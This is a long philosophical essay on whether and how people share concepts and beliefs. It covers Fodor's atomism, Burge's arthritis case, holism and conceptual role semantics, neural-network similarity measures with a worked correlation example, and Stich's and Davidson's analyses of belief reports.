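Dalton and John still agree about much, including that atoms make up ordinary matter. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) held that two people could share a concept without any such agreement. Fodor (2004) notes that cognitive psychologists routinely test whether a creature has a concept by checking whether the creature can tell things that fall under the concept from things that don't. Putnam would fail that test for elms, but Fodor denies that having a concept is a matter of what one knows.

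His own theory has two parts. The first is that a concept's content consists entirely in lawlike relations between the mind and the world (Horsey 2006, *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*). The second is atomism, which *Atomism pluralism and conceptual content* (2020) defines as the thesis that a concept's relations to other concepts play no part in its identity.

Suppose Ana recognises cats by sight and thinks they are animals, while Ben, who is blind, recognises them by their purring and thinks they are small machines. They might not share a single belief about cats. But if cats reliably cause one mental symbol to occur in Ana and perhaps a different one in Ben, then on Fodor's account both symbols mean *cat*. On this account, whether two token thoughts belong to the same type depends on what their symbols are lawfully connected to, not on what the symbols look like or which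 beliefs surround them.

The obvious difficulty is error. A fox at dusk may also make Ana think "cat", so the theory must explain why her symbol doesn't mean *cat or fox at dusk*. Fodor replied that the fox's connection to the symbol depends on the cat's. If cats did not cause the symbol, foxes at dusk would not either, but cats would still cause it even if foxes never did. Twin Earth is harder for him because XYZ would cause Oscar₁ to think "water" just as H₂O does, so he needs some reason to count only one of these connections.

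Jerry Fodor can account for people who think about things they cannot recognise. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he treats experts as instruments. Putnam's thoughts about elms may depend on a forester in the same way that a parent's thoughts about a child's fever may depend on a thermometer.

Fodor thought that psychology could not do without shared concepts. Thirsty people who believe that there is water in the fridge tend to open it. That generalisation explains what many people do only if they can have the same belief and the same desire. If every difference in what people believed about water gave them a different concept, each person would need a separate psychology. Glock, in *Concepts*, reports that defenders of Fodor's kind of theory accept shareability as a "non-negotiable constraint", but argues that Frege's objection to private thoughts still counts against the theory, even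 when its defenders distinguish types from tokens.

The same appeal to psychology can also be used against externalists. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ both go to the tap when they are thirsty, and the explanation seems to be the same. If one wants water and the other wants twater, a psychological generalisation about people who want water covers only the first.

### A concept of the patient's own

Some internalists respond by adding a second kind of content, which duplicates always share and which explains their behaviour. They concede that externalism is right about the content that ordinary belief reports describe. A bolder reply is that Burge's patient had his own concept all along, which applies to the ailment in his thigh as well as to arthritis. On this view, he has the same concept in both communities, and what he told the doctor was true. In *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, Farkas describes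 the corresponding move for a man who sees small shadows in one situation and cracks in another. The internalist says that the man has the same concept in both situations, "crackdow", which covers both shadows and cracks.

When the doctor corrects him, the patient gives up his belief and starts to wonder what else is wrong with his leg. Externalists argue that this makes sense if he took himself and the doctor to be discussing one disease from the start. If he had been expressing a true belief with a concept of his own, he could have kept the belief and changed only his vocabulary, saying "I see that you reserve the word for joints, but I do have the condition I meant."

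That is good evidence, though an internalist can say that the patient took over the doctor's concept when he accepted the correction, without noticing the change. The philosopher Brian Loar raised a more serious objection, which Segal defends. Suppose the patient, whom Segal calls Alf, moves to France and learns the word "arthrite" without realising that it translates "arthritis". He learns that *arthrite* affects only joints. He now says in English that he has arthritis in his thigh, and denies in French that he has *arthrite* there. He is confused but not irrational, so by Frege's constraint he has two concepts. The two words have the same public meaning, so Alf cannot simply be expressing that meaning each time.

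Segal considers this argument nearly as strong as an informal argument in philosophy can be. He then argues, with less confidence, that since Alf means arthritis by "arthrite", he need not mean it by "arthritis". This step seems weak, because Alf could have two concepts of one disease, just as the astronomer has two ways of thinking of Venus. So in Loar's case, Alf and the doctor may still be thinking about the same disease. But the case gives some reason to doubt that they share everything that matters to Alf's reasoning.

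Most philosophers now accept some form of externalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that few deny Burge's view, and the New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying "We're all externalists now." But philosophers who agree that surroundings matter to content can disagree about how badly a person can misunderstand a word and still have the concept.

### Misunderstanding and deference

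A man who has only seen the word "arthritis" on a poster might take it for the name of a Greek island and say that he would like to spend June in Arthritis. He speaks English and would accept correction at once, but nobody would report that his wish is about inflammation of the joints. Verdejo accepts a limit of this kind. On his view, a person's understanding does not determine which concept he has, but he must have some understanding of a proposition to believe it.

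It is hard to say how ignorant or mistaken a person can be about something and still share the community's concept of it. Burge's patient at least knows that arthritis is a painful disease, and Putnam presumably knows that elms are trees, so perhaps one must know roughly what sort of thing is in question. But Burge also describes a man who suspects that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts, and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. Burge holds that the man's strange beliefs are still about sofas. Segal suggests asking the man whether a long upholstered seat made purely for sitting on would be a sofa. If he says no, Segal concludes, he does not mean *sofa* by the word.

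So deferring to others cannot give a speaker a concept unless the speaker already has some minimum understanding of it. Deference is supposed to make up for the rest of what the speaker does not know, and philosophers can understand deference in several ways.

A patient's word "arthritis" might mean what it does to doctors because he intends to use the word as the experts do. Some people do have such intentions, particularly with technical terms, but a child can believe that her grandmother has arthritis without having thought about experts. And if the intention became part of what the patient believes, his belief would be that he has whatever doctors call "arthritis". The doctor's belief is about joints, not about what doctors say, so the two would no longer believe the same thing.

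A disposition to accept correction demands less, since the child may have it without thinking about it. Burge's patient has it even if, as Burge allows, he dies right after speaking. The man with the theory about sofas lacks it, at least when the correction comes from a dictionary, because he knows the usual definition and thinks it is wrong. He might still change his mind if he visited a furniture factory. In his case and in Dalton's, openness to evidence about the things themselves seems to be what counts.

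If membership of a community were enough for having a concept, there would be no need to look for any attitude or disposition, but then the man who wants to visit Arthritis would have the concept too. Membership still matters, because the patient in Burge's second community has the same intentions and dispositions as the patient in the first, and would defer just as readily to a doctor who corrected his use of the word, but the people he defers to are different. An intention or disposition of this kind can connect a speaker to a community's use of a word, but which concept that is depends on the community and the things it uses the word for.

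## Content fixed by a belief's connections, and similarity in place of sameness

Philosophers who want to say what Putnam's two Oscars share when both go to the tap usually look at what the Oscars' thoughts do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, conceptual role theories hold that the content of a thought or word lies in how a thinker uses it, rather than in what it is made of or what accompanies it.

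In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block defines a state's conceptual role as its causes and effects, excluding those that have nothing to do with what the state represents, such as the way depressing thoughts may lower a person's resistance to disease. A conceptual role consists mostly of inferences. Someone has the concept *and*, for example, if she is ready to infer p from "p and q", and to infer "p and q" from p together with q.

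This works well for words that causal accounts like Fodor's have trouble explaining. Cats may cause a symbol to occur in Ana, but nothing in her surroundings plays that role for "unless". It also fits how people learn physics. Teachers cannot define "force" and "mass" in words that students already understand, so students learn such terms together as they learn to solve problems with them. And the theory satisfies Frege's constraint almost automatically. If a rational person accepts one thought and rejects another, she uses them differently, so they have different roles. Alf's thoughts about *arthritis* and *arthrite* differ in this way, as the astronomer's two thoughts did.

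### How one difference spreads

The trouble starts when two people are compared. The short essay *Sharing narrow content* imagines that one person believes Aristotle was human and another believes he was a poached egg. Suppose Ana holds the first belief and Ben the second, and that both also believe that Aristotle taught Alexander the Great. If every inferential connection counts towards content, they do not share that second belief either:

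1. The content of a belief consists of all the inferences its owner is ready to make to it and from it.
2. From "Aristotle taught Alexander", Ana is ready to infer that a human being taught Alexander. Ben is ready to infer that a poached egg did.
3. Their beliefs about who taught Alexander therefore have different connections, and so different contents.
4. The same reasoning applies to every other belief they have about Aristotle, because each combines with their beliefs about what he was.
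5. It also applies to Alexander, since for Ben he was the pupil of an egg, and from there to Macedon, to Greece and to anything else that either of them connects with these.

The argument would work with any difference in belief in place of the egg, such as one over whether Aristotle liked figs. Any two people disagree about something, and chains of inference connect distant topics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces one from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia". So two people almost never have a belief with the same content. They also cannot share thoughts that neither of them accepts. According to *Sharing narrow content*, Ana and Ben could not even imagine the same thing when both imagine Aristotle teaching Alexander.

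This is holism, and it causes problems within one person's thinking as well as between two people. In Block's example, someone accepts "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. Her inferences change with her opinion, so what she now rejects is not what she used to accept, and strictly speaking she has not changed her mind about anything. Reasoning also becomes hard to describe, because once she accepts a new conclusion, her words no longer mean what they meant in the premises.

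Block partly answers Fodor's complaint that each person would need a separate psychology by pointing out that a psychological law can cover all contents without mentioning any. One such law might be that, for any goal g and any action a, whoever wants g and believes that g requires a will try to do a. This applies to Ana and Ben even if they never have the same goal. Block suggests that wanting water is too specific a subject for a psychological law, just as slippery rocks damaging cars is too specific a subject for a law of physics. But his reply doesn't explain agreement or communication, which require some relation between one person's thoughts and another's.

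### Choosing the connections that count

The obvious repair is to let only some of a belief's connections fix its content, a view called molecularism. A molecularist might say that *chase* means *try to catch*, so anyone who infers each from the other has the concept of chasing, whatever else they believe about it. Ana and Ben could then share a concept of a teacher, and perhaps one of Aristotle, if having that concept doesn't require believing that he was human.

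Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody can list the inferences that fix content without a distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. With that distinction, the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would belong to the meaning of the word, and the inference to "dislikes commitment" would not. Quine had argued that there is no such distinction. Dalton's "Atoms are indivisible" shows why one might agree with him, since it looked true by definition and turned out to be false. And if some inferences fix content but nothing separates them from the rest, it seems that all inferences must fix content.

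Block supports a form of holism, but he calls this last step fallacious. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. He adds that the objection, if it works, is as bad for holists as for molecularists, because if only analytic inferences can fix content, and no inferences are analytic, then no inferences fix content.

The argument has another gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, every connection could help determine content even if some changes in the connections leave the content the same. A student's final grade depends on all her marks, yet two students with different marks can get the same grade. To conclude that Ana and Ben share nothing, a holist has to show that every different pattern of use produces a different content. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument, though anyone who rejects the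 argument on this ground still has to explain which patterns yield the same content.

The American philosopher David Lewis made a proposal of this kind. Suppose that three inferences, A, B and C, are closely linked to the meaning of "if". Lewis would require any two of them rather than all three. Two people who disagree about one of the three can then still mean the same by "if". Block notes that this looser requirement increases the risk that more than one meaning will fit.

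The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami lets the selection of relevant beliefs vary with the occasion. When a host asks Ana whether she would like sugar in her coffee, their shared belief that sugar is sweet is relevant, whatever either thinks about plantations, so on that occasion they share a concept of sugar. This is plausible in the coffee example, but it works less well when one person tells another something new. If the host tells Ana that sugar comes from beets as well as cane, the relevant belief is the one they do not yet share. Bilgrami can exclude disputed beliefs from the shared content, but people often act on those beliefs.

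### Similarity in place of sameness

Some holists accept that people never share exactly the same content but deny that this matters. Gilbert Harman and Block proposed treating meanings as more or less similar, rather than simply the same or different. Block compares this with degrees of belief. A reader may be confident of each sentence in a long history book but doubt that all of them are true. She seems to contradict herself if belief is all or nothing, but not if it comes in degrees. Likewise, if meanings can be more or less similar, someone who gives up the sentence about Bernini rejects something very like what she once accepted.

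It is harder to say what the similarity consists in. If no two people share any belief, their concepts of a cat cannot be similar because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. They only have beliefs that they would express in the same words, which raises the same question about whether "mammal" and "pet" mean the same for both. Some concepts may lack even this overlap in wording. A person who has never been to Omaha may have almost no beliefs about the city that somebody who grew up there would express in the same words. Block concedes that nobody had specified the dimensions along which meanings are supposed to be more or less similar.

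A two-factor theory avoids the circle by giving each belief a reference, fixed by the world, as well as a conceptual role. A theorist can then count Ana's and Ben's beliefs about cats as matching when they have the same truth conditions, and call the beliefs' roles similar when most of the beliefs match. But this uses the externalist's kind of content to define the other kind. Fodor and Lepore also asked what keeps the two factors together, and why a thought could not have the role of a thought about water while referring to the number four.

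Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, asked what use similarity of content would be even if it could be defined. Unlike identical things, similar things are always similar in some particular respect, and the respect can matter. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. Imitation diamonds are similar to diamonds, but a person who wants a diamond will not go to the same lengths for an imitation. So we can't infer what someone will do from a belief and a desire whose contents are merely similar.

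The second example is a weaker objection than it seems, because it concerns a belief and a desire that one person has at one time. A holist can allow that these have exactly the same component, since they belong to the same web. The holist has to replace sameness with similarity only when comparing different people or different times. The Nixon example does count against anyone who lets similarity replace reference, but a two-factor theorist doesn't do that.

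### Measuring similarity by distances

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland based a more definite idea of similarity on artificial neural networks. In a simple network, input values pass through weighted connections to a layer of hidden units, and from there to output units. Each input produces a pattern of activation in the hidden layer. If there are three hidden units, the pattern is three numbers, which give the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional state space. A trained network tends to place inputs of the same category near one another in this space, and Churchland proposed that this nearness is similarity of content.

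Fodor and Lepore replied that this compares points within one space. To compare Ana's concept with Ben's, Churchland needs their spaces to have the same dimensions, representing the same properties. But whether two dimensions represent the same property is a question about sameness of content, which similarity was meant to replace. People also differ in how many neurons they have and how these are connected, so their spaces might not even have the same number of dimensions.

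Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the dimensions don't have to match. They measured the distance between every pair of points within one network, did the same in the other, and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole space doesn't change its distances, and differences of scale don't affect the correlation.

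Two made-up networks each represent the same four items. Network A has two hidden units and places *cat* at (0, 0), *dog* at (3, 0), *hammer* at (3, 4) and *saw* at (0, 4). Network B has three hidden units and its own coordinates. The last column shows what B's distances would be if its points for *dog* and *hammer* changed places.

| Pair | A | B | B with *dog* and *hammer* exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
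| cat–dog | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| cat–hammer | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| cat–saw | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| dog–hammer | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| dog–saw | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| hammer–saw | 3 | 5 | 8 |

For lists a and b with averages ā and b̄, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²].

The correlation between A and B is 8/√(4 × 19.33), or about 0.91. Both networks put the animals close together and the tools close together, so they score as similar even though their spaces have different dimensions. After the exchange, B puts a cat close to a hammer, and its correlation with A is −0.91.

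Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways to imitate species with different senses. Three encodings used measurements of the light from each sample at different wavelengths. The first gave these as 12 decimal numbers, the second wrote them as 96 binary digits, and the third spread each number over five units. The fourth encoding gave only the sample's position in the list, as three digits, which carried some information because the list was in order of colour. The researchers trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights.

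Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 between those with different encodings of the light. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.93 with other networks trained on the same encoding. Their hidden layers had low correlations with the inputs (0.23 for the encoding in decimals), so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement they received.

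This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could compare spaces with different dimensions. The evidence that different senses lead to the same arrangement is weaker. The decimal and five-unit encodings correlated at nearly 1 before any training. The list positions had almost no correlation with the other encodings, and in those comparisons the hidden layers agreed less. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on the light and networks trained on list positions was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

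The score also depends on which points are compared. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated the colour experiments with similar results and then trained networks to recognise individual people from photographs. For networks with 5 to 25 hidden units, the average correlations over all photographs were 0.83 and 0.74 in two collections. Townsend then averaged each person's photographs into one typical point, as Churchland had recommended, and compared the distances between those points. The correlation fell to 0.07 in both collections. The overall scores were probably high because all the networks put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people further apart. But the networks differed in which people they placed near each other. With 80 hidden units, the correlation for the typical points was about 0.8.

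The similarity score also depends on the formula. Churchland suggested dividing the difference between each pair of corresponding distances by their sum, averaging the results and subtracting the average from 1. This gives A and B a similarity of 0.79, but it gives A and an exact copy of A at twice the size only 0.67, although their correlation is 1. Choosing between the two measures therefore requires deciding whether a difference in size is a difference in content.

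Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare a computer model with a brain, because they have to say which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, avoid this by comparing the patterns of similarity among each system's responses. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead researchers about how the systems work. This limitation is serious for a conceptual role theorist, since two systems with similar patterns might still use their representations differently.

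### Which point is which

Because the four points in network A form a rectangle, swapping the labels *cat* and *hammer*, and also *dog* and *saw*, leaves every distance between labelled points the same. The correlation with B also stays at 0.91. Someone who had only the distances could not tell which points stand for animals and which for tools. So if a point's content depends only on its position relative to other points, nothing makes the point at (0, 0) a concept of cats.

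Churchland thought there would generally be only one way to match two structures. He may be right about large and irregular ones. Two hundred concepts are unlikely to form anything as symmetrical as a rectangle, and most relabellings would change many of the distances between them. But some relabellings might fit almost as well as the correct labels, and when two structures match only approximately, that could be enough to cause doubt about which labels are correct.

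Even a unique match between two structures would pair their points without settling what either structure is about. Four towns at the corners of a rectangle, three kilometres by four, have the same distances between them as the points in A. A network that stored a map of the towns could therefore have a correlation of 1 with A, but it would have no concept of a cat.

Laakso and Cottrell do not face this difficulty in their experiments, because they presented the colour samples and assume that each point is labelled by the sample that produced it. That is reasonable, but a connection to the world then supplies part of what the distances cannot. The two Oscars also show why such a connection matters, since their concepts have the same arrangement but the liquids that would label one of the points are different. For Aristotle, there is no sample to present. Ana and Ben can both respond to his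 name, but people can use one name with different contents.

### Chains of similar concepts

Sameness is transitive. If Ana's concept is the same as Ben's, and Ben's is the same as Cara's, then Ana's is the same as Cara's. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive. Suppose each person's concept is a vector, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose also that two people count as sharing a concept if the cosine is at least 0.9. Ana's vector is 20 degrees from Ben's, and Cara's is another 20 degrees from Ben's in the same direction. The cosine of 20 degrees is 0.94, so Ben shares a concept with both Ana and Cara. The cosine of 40 degrees is 0.77, so Ana and Cara do not share one. After five steps of 20 degrees, the angle is 100 degrees and the cosine is below zero. A community could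 therefore be linked by pairs of people whose concepts are similar enough, even though there is no concept that everybody shares.

Fodor and Lepore describe a looser chain, in which the respect of similarity changes between steps. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions. A fixed measure prevents this by keeping the respect the same. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* recommends measures that are also true distances, so that two systems close to a third cannot be far from each other. Angles have this property, so Ana and Cara can be at most 40 degrees apart, however many dimensions there are. This limits how fast differences accumulate, but it doesn't make similarity above a threshold transitive.

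The lack of transitivity helps in one case, that of the astronomer and her well-informed colleague. The case is a problem only if understanding requires sameness of content. If understanding requires only enough similarity, his single thought can be similar enough to both of hers for him to understand her, even though her two thoughts are not similar enough to each other to count as the same.

One could also drop the threshold and report only degrees. This loses little in explaining communication, since people can communicate more or less well, but disagreement is harder to explain. If Ana says that Nixon is dead and Ben denies only the similar claim that Nixon is comatose on his deathbed, they may both be right. A two-factor theorist can say that people contradict each other when their thoughts have the same reference and one accepts what the other rejects, and reserve similarity of role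 for explaining what people do. Block reports that Putnam and Stephen Stich went further and held that translators must decide, based on their own purposes, how much weight to give each kind of similarity.

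## Attributing a belief by analogy with one's own

If purposes can decide how much weight each kind of similarity gets, the purposes that matter may be those of the person reporting the belief. Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, holds that when Ana says "Ben believes that Venus is bright", she is comparing Ben's state with one of her own, the one she would express by sincerely saying "Venus is bright", rather than relating him to a proposition. On this view, someone can truly report that Ana and Ben both believe that Venus is bright even if the two share no object of belief, as long as each is in a state sufficiently like the reporter's.

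### The reporter's own state as a sample

Stich's analysis of Ana's report has four parts:

1. Ben has a belief, meaning an inner state that interacts with his perceptions, desires and other beliefs in the way that beliefs typically do.
2. Ana performs "Venus is bright" as a small piece of play-acting, without asserting it.
3. If she had said it sincerely, one belief of hers would have played the central part in causing her to say it.
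4. Ben's state is similar to that belief.

Part 3 is hypothetical because reporters often lack the belief they report. Probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, but we could still say that a confused tourist believes it.

Belief states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the further beliefs that surround them (Stich calls this ideological similarity), or in the reference of the words that express them. The conversation determines which of these matters most, just as whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or more like Cuba depends on whether the speakers are discussing climate or politics. The producers of a quiz show might say that little Alice knows that E = mc², and so decide not to make it the grand prize question. But if Alice had to use the equation to solve a problem, they would probably deny that she even believes it.

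Reference matters most when two men say "Ike was a politician" about different people, such as an American talking about Dwight Eisenhower and a Victorian Englishman talking about another Ike. The mental states they express may play much the same part in each man's thinking, but most people would say the men have different beliefs.

### Mrs T and the two buttons

Stich's best-known example comes from a real patient, Mrs T, who followed politics closely and was shocked when an assassin killed President William McKinley in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, and Stich supposes for simplicity that nothing else was wrong with her. She first forgot recent events, and later who George Washington was. Shortly before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley. "He was assassinated," she said at once. But she couldn't say whether assassinated people die, what death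 is, or whether she herself was dead.

Before her illness, Mrs T clearly believed that McKinley was assassinated. Stich thinks that by the end she no longer did, though she did not stop at any one moment. Her state became less and less like ours as the beliefs around it disappeared.

He then changes the context. Mrs T sees her husband in a booth, apparently receiving painful electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that the red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button will stop them if he was not. She rushes to press the red button, and it now seems natural to say that she does so because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. In this context we care about how her state leads to action, and her ignorance about death hardly matters.

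The button case seems to me weaker evidence than Stich takes it to be. Mrs T might press the red button just because she accepts the sentence "McKinley was assassinated", whatever it still means to her. Someone who thinks that belief is a relation to a proposition can say the same about Alice and her equation. The gradual loss is harder for them to explain because they have to say when the relation ended, though they could answer that "believes" is vague, as "bald" is. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich himself doubts his evidence, because it was what he and a few colleagues and graduate students found natural to say, and later studies suggest that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's.

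### Reports as performances

Stich took the idea of play-acting from Davidson, and notes that Quine had held a similar view. According to Quine, when we report someone's thought, we imagine ourselves in that person's state of mind and say what would come naturally to us in it. He called this "an essentially dramatic act", which we can judge only as better or worse for a particular purpose. We can do this even for a mouse, because we supply the words and the mouse only has to be in a state that makes them apt.

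Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, gave an account of how such reports work in grammar and logic. He splits "Galileo said that the earth moves" into two sentences:

Galileo said that. The earth moves.

In "Galileo said that the earth moves", "that" refers to the reporter's own utterance of "The earth moves", as if the reporter were pointing at it. "Galileo said that" is true if Galileo made an utterance that matches the reporter's in import, which makes the two of them "samesayers". Galileo's utterance was in Italian, and the English words are only the reporter's means of describing what he said.

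This explains why the report that Galileo said the earth moves does not entail that he said the third planet from the sun moves, even though the earth is that planet. A reporter who changes the report's second sentence makes "that" refer to a different utterance, and Galileo may have said nothing that matches it.

Some critics object that Galileo could have said that the earth moves even if English had never existed. Lepore and Loewer (1989), in *You Can Say That Again*, answer that an actual English utterance can match what Galileo says in a possible situation without English. In the same way, a hill could have been as tall as the Eiffel Tower even if nobody had built the tower. They also describe a woman who points at a Saab 900 and says she wants a car like that. Someone else can correctly report what she said while pointing at a different Saab 900.

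Davidson's account has an awkward consequence for logic. The argument "Galileo said that the earth moves, so Galileo said that the earth moves" looks obviously valid, but on his account its form doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because the two uses of "that" refer to different utterances. Lepore and Loewer add the missing premise that the two utterances samesay each other. Any English speaker who considers the argument already knows this. A theory of propositions doesn't need the premise, because both sentences refer to the same proposition.

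Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, objects that the reporter's utterance doesn't match Galileo's. Galileo's present tense concerned his own time, whereas the reporter's concerns a time centuries later. A reporter can shift the tense, as in "Galileo said that the earth moved", but that doesn't help Davidson, because "The earth moved", uttered on its own today, isn't what Galileo said either.

### What makes two people samesayers

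If samesayers are people whose utterances have the same import, Davidson seems to have assumed the sameness that a theory of shared belief should explain. He admits relying on a judgement that two utterances are synonymous, but he treats that judgement as an unanalysed part of how we report speech and doesn't base a theory of language on it. This reply is fair given his aim of finding the logical form of reports, but it doesn't explain what Galileo and the reporter have in common.

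Lepore and Loewer say that two utterances samesay each other when people who understand them can learn the same things from them, mainly about the conditions under which the utterances are true. They concede that it may be impossible to explain the relation in other terms. They then extend the account from speech to belief by letting a brain state samesay an utterance, which they regard as uncontroversial. I think this step most needs an argument. Nobody learns about the world by hearing and understanding a brain state, so their explanation of samesaying does not carry over.

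Davidson doubted that there is always a fact about whether two people have said the same thing. Suppose someone says, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator," then adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point it becomes more sensible to report that he said there was an orange in the refrigerator. Before that point, we could either translate his word as "hippopotamus" and attribute odd beliefs to him, or translate it differently and attribute ordinary ones. Davidson held that in some cases nothing settles which translation is right, even in principle.

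Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, gives the example of a German speaker who says that praying before meals is a family's "Gewohnheit". Whether to translate this as "habit" or "custom" depends on what exactly the family does, and translators decide by judging how similar the case is to familiar examples. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, concludes that samesaying belongs to pragmatics, the study of how speakers use sentences in context, rather than semantics. If so, Davidson's relation is closer to Stich's similarity than to identity of content.

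### Words that do the same job

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) gave a more definite answer about what matches. In *Meaning as functional classification* (1974), he treats "'Und' in German means *and*" as classifying the German word rather than relating it to an abstract object, the meaning. In his notation, •and• is a common noun that applies to any word, in any language, that does the job "and" does in English. A German "und" is an •and•, just as a piece of ivory and a bottle cap can both be kings if the players move them as kings.

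A word's function has three parts. English speakers say "red" in response to red things, infer "coloured" from "red", and act on what they say, as when they stop at a red light. The German word "rot" has the same function, so it is a •red•. Sellars modelled thought on speech, so if Ana and a Greek speaker both believe that Venus is bright, both are ready to think a •Venus is bright•, a thought with the same function in each of them. The English sentence between the dots is only a sample of the sentences with that function, and a Greek philosopher would use a Greek one.

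Since this is a conceptual role theory, Sellars also needs to say how closely two words' roles must match. The match need not be perfect for the classification to be useful, just as two versions of chess can both have kings even if their castling rules differ slightly. Gauker complains that Sellars never makes clear what the moves and transitions are. He also objects that Sellars modelled thought on people talking to themselves, and so neglected how they communicate with one another.

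### Weighing beliefs

Davidson, in later work, and Robert Matthews, in *The Measure of Mind* (2007), compare the propositions in belief reports to the numbers in reports of weight or temperature, which only record physical facts.

Someone can compare bags on a balance, and can also put several bags in one pan. To describe the results, we assign each bag x a number w(x) so that

w(a) > w(b) exactly when a outweighs b, and

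w(a and b together) = w(a) + w(b).

If one assignment meets these conditions, so does any other that multiplies every number by the same positive constant. One kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so a bag that weighs 2 kilograms weighs about 4.4 pounds. It is a fact about the bags that this one is twice as heavy as a 1-kilogram bag, since that holds on either scale, but whether its number is even depends on the scale.

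For beliefs, sentences or propositions take the place of numbers. Suppose two of Ben's states together cause a third. A reporter might assign "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the match is off" to the first two, and "The match is off" to the third. The logical relations between the sentences correspond to the causal relations between the states. Ana and Ben share a belief in the way two bags share a weight. Each has a state with the right place in his or her thinking, and we use the proposition to record that place. Davidson used the comparison to make indeterminacy look harmless. Two schemes of translation that both fit everything the man with the refrigerator says and does may differ only as kilograms differ from pounds.

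We can prove which changes of scale leave the facts about weight unchanged. Decision theorists have proved similar results for degrees of belief and desire, but their proofs assume events or propositions to which the degrees attach. Anyone who wants to treat propositions as mere measures must explain those too. It is also far from clear that "hippopotamus" and "orange" are two units for one quantity.

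### The dog and its bone

Saying that two states hold corresponding places draws an analogy in the strict sense, in which a is to b as c is to d. This differs from similarity, which is a matter of having features in common, as two oranges do. Gills are to a fish as lungs are to a dog, but gills do not look much like lungs.

A dog called Rex buries a bone under a hedge and goes back the next day to dig there. His owner says, "He believes that his bone is under the hedge." If this means that Rex is in a state similar to a human belief, one could object that the two are not similar enough. Stich considers this objection in the case of Fido, a dog who chases a squirrel and then barks up an oak tree. Fido would do the same if he had chased a squirrel-shaped machine with the right smell, and he may have no idea that squirrels are animals. Rex presumably doesn't know that bones come from animals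 either. Stich concludes that such reports are true in conversations that require only rough similarity and false in those that require more. On his view, philosophers who deny that animals have beliefs are thinking of conversations of the second kind.

The owner can also defend her attribution by strict analogy. Rex's state is related to his digging as her belief that her keys are in the drawer is related to her opening it. His burying the bone corresponds to her putting the keys away, and if somebody has moved the bone, his sniffing around the empty hole corresponds to her searching the rest of the desk. Rex doesn't have to think of bones as she does for the analogy to hold. It supports the prediction that he will dig there again tomorrow, but not that he will infer that an animal has died, because nothing in Rex corresponds to her knowledge of anatomy.

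The owner's belief is about keys and Rex's is about a bone, so the analogy between them doesn't determine what either belief is about. Neither does a match between the distances in two networks determine what they represent. Stich borrows an example from Fodor in which a program that simulates the Six Day War and one that simulates a game of chess happen to have identical machine code. To report that Rex's belief is about his bone, the owner also has to rely on Rex's past dealings with it.

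Stich's own account needs strict analogy in at least one case. Suppose a hiker believes that a bear is attacking him. If I sincerely said "A bear is attacking him", the belief I expressed would lead me to go for help, while the hiker's belief makes him curl up in a ball. His belief corresponds to the one I would express by "A bear is attacking me", since it relates to him as that belief would relate to me.

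### A sample that varies with the reporter

If a belief report compares a person's state with the reporter's own, its truth seems to depend on who makes it. According to the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, the Nuer people of East Africa believed that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices was an ox. An English reader who tries to imagine sincerely asserting this will probably first imagine having gone mad, and may conclude that the Nuer are irrational. A reader who has learned more about their rituals may be able to imagine a sane person's reasons for saying it. A Nuer speaker doesn't need to imagine the state, because he is already in it.

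Stich accepts that reports are relative in this way but denies that this makes them vague. A gallery visitor who calls a Velázquez and a Rembrandt "very similar" means something loose, while a laboratory expert who says the same of the Rembrandt and a forgery may be wrong if the forger left out an earring. Each remark is true or false once its context has fixed a standard. Relativity also does not imply that there are no beliefs until somebody reports them. Mountains had heights before anyone invented the metre, and the Nuer were likewise already in whatever states they were in when Evans-Pritchard arrived.

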